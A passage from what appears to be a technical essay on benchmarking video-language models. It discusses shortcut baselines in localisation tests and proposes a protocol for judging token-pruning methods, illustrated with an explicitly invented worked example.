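Their experiment gives better evidence of the first failure than of the second. They asked five models whether an object changed direction after a collision, using 50 ordinary clips and 50 that violated expectations. GPT-4o scored 59% on the ordinary clips and 47% on the surprising ones, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57% and 63%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 60% and 62%. If expectations were the main problem, the surprising clips should have been harder for all the models. The sample is small and the models are old, so the experiment is only weak evidence about either failure.

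Moezzi and colleagues want every benchmark to meet three requirements: scores should fall when the frames are shuffled, reversed or otherwise disrupted; models should have to identify when the evidence appears in the video; and people should be able to check each claim about motion or cause against visible changes.

The first requirement is too narrow if researchers test it only by shuffling, because it could exclude both the speed questions that Rahman examined and questions about small static details.

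Localisation tests make lucky answers less likely, but they have shortcuts too. In a medical benchmark from *Evidence-Aligned Benchmarking and Learning for Medical Video Language Models* (2026), 30% of the temporal test questions ask about an event that never occurs. Always answering "none" scores 35.9 on that test. On a related task, which asks when safety criteria are met during surgery, always answering "never met" scores 66.4, higher than every trained model. Localisation tests therefore need a constant-answer baseline and a separate score for questions where the event does occur.

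Moezzi and colleagues also point out that relying on static cues fails when something unusual happens, such as a car reversing unexpectedly. They accept that static cues are a sensible and efficient choice in the average case, because objects and settings predict most everyday actions and processing a few frames takes much less computation than processing continuous motion.

Coarse tests are adequate for many uses. A program that sorts holiday clips into beaches and mountains doesn't need to perceive which way a wave is moving, so its benchmark shouldn't penalise it for missing this. But a score on such a test doesn't justify approving a model for monitoring traffic or surgery, where fine detail matters.

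### A protocol for judging an efficiency method

Researchers who compare pruning methods can't usually rebuild the benchmarks, but they can choose better combinations of tests. The evidence on pruning and benchmark design supports the following protocol:

1. Run the unpruned model and several plain baselines, such as fewer frames, smaller frames, random dropping and an even grid of tokens. Match them on measured running time, because an elaborate method also spends time choosing tokens.
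2. Use at least one general multiple-choice test, one test with minimal pairs, one open description task and one localisation task. Check that the unpruned model scores well above chance on each.
3. For every test, report the score of a model without video and of the best constant answer. Correct the losses for guessing.
4. Compare methods question by question and give error bars. If several questions share a video, resample whole videos, as Piercy and colleagues do.
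5. Test several retention ratios, and tune the method's settings on data outside the tests.

The last step matters because the ranking of methods can depend on the share of tokens removed. When Liao and colleagues averaged scores across eight image benchmarks, VisionZip was the best of four pruning methods with 75%, 89% and 99% of the tokens removed, but DART was best with 94% and 96% removed. Simply downsizing the image beat all four methods at every rate.

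### How the protocol can change a verdict

Suppose a new method, M, keeps the 10% of visual tokens with the highest attention. Ranking the tokens takes time, so a plain grid that keeps 12% of them runs equally fast. All numbers in this example are invented. The floor is the score of guessing or of the best constant answer, and the corrected losses are relative to this floor.

| Test | Floor | Full model | M | Grid | M's corrected loss | Grid's corrected loss |
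|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General multiple choice | 25% | 62.0% | 60.5% | 58.5% | 4% | 9% |
| Minimal pairs | 25% | 45.0% | 33.0% | 38.0% | 60% | 35% |
| Open description | 0% | 40.0% | 32.0% | 36.0% | 20% | 10% |
| Finding events | 14% | 34.0% | 29.0% | 20.0% | 25% | 70% |

A paper that used only the first test would report that M keeps 97.6% of the original score and beats the grid. With 2,000 questions, M's lead over the grid might be 2.0 points with a 95% interval of ±1.6, which would be statistically significant.

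The minimal pairs reverse that ranking. Of 400 pairs, M solves 30 that the grid misses, and the grid solves 50 that M misses, so M is 5.0 points behind (±4.4). M also loses more than half of the full model's ability to tell such pairs apart. The grid is better at description too, but M is much better at finding events.

At 25% retention, M scores 43.5% on the pairs, 1.5 points below the full model. If the interval is ±3.0 points, the loss could be zero or as large as 4.5 points, which is more than a fifth of the model's margin over chance. This setting looks promising, but researchers would need to test more pairs before calling it safe.

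With M, 10% of the tokens is therefore enough only for some uses. A company that sorts clips by setting could reasonably accept the 4% loss on general questions for the extra speed, but one that needs to know whether a worker fastened or unfastened a strap should not use M with so few tokens.
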